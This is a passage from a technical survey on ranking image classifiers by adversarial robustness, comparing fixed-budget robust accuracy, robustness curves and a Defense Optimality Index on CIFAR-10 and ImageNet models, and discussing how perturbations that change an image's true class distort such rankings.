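Robustness curves can cross any number of times. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers and a set of data such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Their construction uses points on a line, with class 0 to the left of −d and class 1 to the right of d. The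 first classifier separates the classes at −d, close only to the class 0 points, and the second separates them at d, close only to the class 1 points. If the points' distances to the nearer boundary alternate between the two classes, the classifiers lose accuracy alternately as the budget grows, and the more robust one changes each time.

They also found crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks. They used PGD throughout, so only the budget differs between the columns.

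| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

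### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget for each norm. The paper describes evaluations of more than 120 models. Croce and colleagues also invite outside evaluations with attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness.

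Using the same budget and attack for every entry makes the results comparable, which they rarely were when each defence's developers chose their own test. But the ranking applies only to the chosen budget, which critics have questioned. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at that size. Being easy to detect doesn't establish whether the images still show their original class.

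### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose to rank models without choosing a budget. Their Defense Optimality Index compares each model with an imaginary composite that is as robust on every image as the best model in the pool. If d(x; f) is the distance that the attack ensemble finds for image x and model f, the composite's distance is

$$d_{\text{def}}(x)=\max_{f} d(x;f).$$

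The index is the area under the model's robustness curve divided by the area under the composite's. Both areas cover budgets from zero to ε_def, the budget at which the composite fails on every image. For U and V, the composite's distances are 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, so ε_def is 1.8 and the average distance is 1.12. The index is 0.70/1.12, or 62.5%, for U and 1.00/1.12, or 89.3%, for V.

No model's distance on any image can exceed ε_def, so the range always includes every model's whole curve. The area is then the model's average distance, counting images it misclassifies before any attack as zero, so the index ranks models in the same order as the average distance. Adding a model to the pool can lower the other models' scores but can't change their order.

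Counting initial mistakes as a distance of zero mixes accuracy with robustness. A model that is right on 80% of images, each at a distance of 1.25, ties with one that is right on all of them at a distance of 1. Cinà and colleagues warn that the area therefore doesn't allow a fair comparison of models with different ordinary accuracies. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget also mixes the two, but it counts an initial mistake no more heavily than an error just inside the budget.

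### Thirty models in three orders

Scionis and colleagues' tables allow the attack and the summary to be changed separately. They cover 20 CIFAR-10 models (C1 to C20) and ten ImageNet models (I1 to I10), with 1,000 images for each model and norm. In the table below, "change of attack" means replacing AutoAttack with the 12,000-query minimal-norm ensemble at the same ε. "Change of summary" means keeping the ensemble and replacing robust accuracy at ε with the index. Tied models each receive the average of their ranks.

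| Dataset, norm and ε | Largest move after a change of attack | Largest move after a change of summary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 1 place | 1 place |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 2 places | 11 places |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1 place | 2 places |
| ImageNet, ℓ1, 40 | 1 place | 1 place |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3 | 1 place | 1 place |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | none | 3 places |

The comparison does not cleanly separate the two kinds of attack, since AutoAttack includes FAB and the ensembles include APGD-min. Still, switching between AutoAttack and the ensembles never moved a model by more than two places in the ranking. Most of these moves are between models whose results differ by a few images out of 1,000, so they could easily be due to chance.

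The eleven-place move belongs to C8. These are the CIFAR-10 results in ℓ2 for nine of the models, with ranks among all 20 in brackets:

| Model | Norm used in training | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Ensemble at 0.5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% (1) | 77.1% (1) | 82.0 (1) |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% (2) | 73.4% (2) | 70.4 (4) |
| C13 | ℓ2 | 73.3% (3) | 73.3% (3) | 74.2 (2) |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% (4) | 70.3% (5) | 59.5 (8) |
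| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9% (5) | 70.1% (6) | 58.3 (9) |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 70.3% (6) | 70.4% (4) | 63.7 (5) |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 64.2% (13) | 62.7% (13) | 54.2 (16) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% (14) | 62.2% (14) | 73.9 (3) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% (16) | 58.9% (15) | 60.4 (7) |

AutoAttack and the ensemble give exactly the same robust accuracy for C8, so its rise from 14th to third is due entirely to how the results are summarized. At a perturbation size of 0.5, C9's robust accuracy is more than 11 points below C19's, but its average distance is slightly longer. Scionis and colleagues plot the two models' curves, which cross beyond 0.5.

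ℓ2 probably differs so much from ℓ1 because the budgets fall at different points on the curves. Apart from three models with almost no robustness in either norm, the models still have between 58% and 77% robust accuracy in ℓ2 at 0.5, so the fixed-budget ranking doesn't reflect how far away the errors are for most of the images. In ℓ1 at 12, the same 17 models have between 4% and 52%, so the ranking already depends on how robust they are to fairly large perturbations, and the index adds little.

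In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the index ranks models in mostly the same order as robust accuracy at 8/255. C6 rises from third to first, although its robust accuracy under the ensemble was 66.7%, compared with 67.9% for C4 and 67.8% for C19. Its average distance is about 5% longer than theirs. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, I3 falls from first to fourth. It led I9 by one image in robust accuracy (54.1% to 54.0%) but trails it on the index (75.0 to 83.9).

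When two models' curves cross, their order on the index doesn't always reverse. I3 leads I1 by almost nine points at 4/255 and falls behind at larger budgets, but its average distance is still slightly higher, at 75.0 against 74.1.

No summary of results in one norm determines how models rank in another. C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2, while C8 ranks 16th in ℓ∞ and third in ℓ2. The norm can affect the comparison even for linear classifiers. If two have weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) and equal score gaps, both boundaries are a fifth of the gap away in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the first boundary is a seventh of the gap away, while the second is still a fifth.

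### When the attack matters more

All this holds for two strong evaluations. A single attack can produce a very different order, especially when some of the models have masked gradients. The four CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results show this:

| Attack | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Huge logits | Wang and Zhang | Mądry and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All |
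| Targeted FAB | k-Winners-Take-All | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Huge logits |
| All four attacks | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | k-Winners-Take-All | Huge logits |

APGD and FAB rank different networks as the most robust, and both are wrong. The network that is most robust against the full package of attacks ranks third under one and second under the other. Neither kind of attack ranks models reliably on its own if it fails badly on even one of them.

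Weak attack settings can also change how models rank. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 defences with 15 attacks and found that the relative robustness of two defences could depend on the number of iterations as well as on the perturbation budget. Rankings from strong ensembles of attacks are less sensitive to such settings. When Scionis and colleagues raised their ensemble from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the order on the index stayed the same in six of eight combinations of dataset and norm, and changed only slightly in the other two.

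### How far the order moves with ε

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten models moved at least two places.

These figures cover the whole range of budgets, including some far from those people use. At budgets close to zero, models rank mainly by ordinary accuracy. At very large budgets, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero and a few images decide the ranks. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) compares 17 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2 over a narrower range. AutoAttack's rankings at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7 had a Spearman correlation of 0.9485, where 1 means identical orders. For 17 models, that corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. So a modest error in choosing ε changes the overall ranking little,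 even if particular pairs swap.

Li and colleagues also measured average distances for those models with Carlini and Wagner's attack, on 500 images from a generative model. The rank correlation between these distances and AutoAttack's robust accuracy at 0.5 on the same images is about 0.85. The same model leads both rankings, but one model moves from 13th to seventh and another from a tie for eighth to 13th. The rankings differ in both the attack and the summary measure, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the changes.

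The choice of images had a larger effect. At the same budget, AutoAttack's rankings of the models on the generated images and on the real test set had a correlation of only 0.73. With 500 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, and many of the models differ by less than that, so some of the disagreement between published rankings is noise.

### What the area includes

Both summaries count the original label as correct no matter how the attack has changed the image. With a fixed ε, this affects only examples within that budget. The index includes every distance up to ε_def, so a model can raise its score by still predicting the original label on images whose true class has changed.

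Suppose people's labels for the five images above all change at a distance of 0.9. A perfect classifier would change its label there too, for an average distance of 0.9. V's average is 1.0, so it would rank higher than the perfect classifier, as model R did on a single input. V's advantage comes from images 3, 4 and 5, where it keeps the old label up to 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8. If the evaluator counts every distance above 0.9 as 0.9, V's average falls to 0.66 and U's stays at 0.70, so the perfect classifier ranks first, U second and V third.

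How often this happens in the real index depends on ε_def, which Scionis and colleagues define but give no values for. ε_def has to be larger than every budget at which some model still has robust accuracy above zero.

| Dataset and norm | What is known about ε_def | Sizes at which people's labels have changed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Above 8/255, where C4 keeps 67.9% | Within 8/255, for some AutoAttack images |
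| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Above 0.5, where C11 keeps 77.1%, and probably above 1.7 | At most 1.74, for the same images |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Above 4/255, where I3 keeps 54.1% | 16/255, in one case |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | Above 3, where I4 keeps 31.3% | 19 and 22, in two cases |

The estimate of 1.7 combines results from two papers. C5 and C11 appear to be models that Li and colleagues also tested, with average ℓ2 distances of 1.08 and 1.49. Dividing these by the models' index scores, 63.7% and 82.0%, gives the composite an average distance of about 1.7 or 1.8. Li and colleagues' generated images were easier for the models than real photographs, so the true average may be lower. But ε_def is the composite's largest distance over 1,000 images, which is normally well above the average.

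The same figures suggest that most of the index depends on perturbations larger than the usual budget of ε = 0.5. The area under a robustness curve between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5 is at most 0.5, so if C11's average distance is 1.49, at least 66% of its area lies beyond that budget. If distances on real photographs were a quarter shorter, the share would still be more than half.

On CIFAR-10, the index includes budgets at which Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images had changed class. On ImageNet, its range may or may not include budgets at which images are known to change class. This does not show that C8 ranks third because of images that changed class, since its longer distances may come from photographs that are still recognisable. Nobody has published an index with a cap, which would show how many of C8's eleven places remain.

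### The whole curve or a cap

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed robustness curves to understand robustness beyond a single perturbation size. Risse and colleagues later argued that these curves should be the standard tool for comparing models. They looked at 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at only one perturbation size.

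They also worry that developers will fit their models to the test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the curves of two models changed slope at about 0.1, the budget their developers had trained them for. Training may have moved the boundary just past the budget that evaluators would test, which would improve the score at 0.1 and do little beyond it. Evaluators would need the curve to detect this, because a single score doesn't show what happens at other budgets.

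But Risse and colleagues write that some notion of scale remains necessary, especially when curves cross, and they look for it in the distances between differently labelled images. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two with different labels are 0.27 apart in ℓ∞ and 3.61 apart in ℓ2. They conclude that a model has to trade accuracy against robustness from about that distance on. The trade-off actually begins at half that distance, which in ℓ2 is 1.8, about the estimated average distance of the composite.

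The arguments for reporting whole curves and for capping ε are compatible. Plotting the full curve does no harm, because readers can ignore the part where the labels are doubtful. Reducing the curve to one number is a problem when that part gets the same weight as the rest. An index computed only up to the cap would still use more information than robust accuracy at one ε.

Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found that C9's curve was below C6's at every budget, so C6 ranks ahead at any single ε, by the full area and by the area up to any common cap. Checking for this before computing an index would show which pairs of models need a decision about the cap. Scionis and colleagues advise developers to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their purpose.

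### Leaving out class-changing examples

Using the same cap for every image is crude because some images change class under much smaller perturbations than others. The alternative is to have people inspect the examples and discard those that no longer show the original class. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 such images for one model, its score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Ranking several models this way raises additional problems.

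Reusing their list for other models would be unfair. The attacked model failed on all 727 images, so removing them could only raise its score. Suppose a second model was right on 7,300 of the 10,000 images, including 300 of the 727. On the remaining 9,273 images, it would score 75.5%, and the first model's lead would grow from 0.7 points to 4.0.

Judging each model on its own examples isn't enough either, because the two models can end up being scored on different images. If 900 of the second model's examples had changed class and all of them were failures, excluding them would raise its score to 7,300 out of 9,100, or 80.2%. That would put it above the first model, which had fewer failures excluded.

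Discarding an example doesn't prove that the model is robust on that photograph, because another error within the budget may preserve the class. Counting all 727 images as successes would give 80.98%, which is an upper limit. Finding the actual figure would require resuming the attack to look for misclassified images that people would still give the original label.

Minimal-norm attacks allow a fairer comparison, because an image's distance to the true class boundary is the same for every model. If an example made with C4 turns a horse into a dog at 7/255, then a change of that size is enough to change that photograph's true class, whichever model is being tested. The evaluator could then cap every model's distance on that photograph at 7/255. Class changes that people made by hand could lower the cap further. Each cap would still be only an upper bound on the distance to the true class boundary,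 so some models might keep an undeserved advantage.

Thirty models, 1,000 images and four norms give 120,000 perturbed images to label, and three opinions on each would require 360,000 judgments. Evaluators could avoid much of that work by labelling only the images with larger perturbations, and only for pairs of models whose ranking depends on them.

Limits of this kind would stop a model from gaining when it keeps its original answer after an image's class has changed, but they wouldn't penalise the mistake. To penalise it, the ranking would need a second score that measures how often the model agrees with people on such images.
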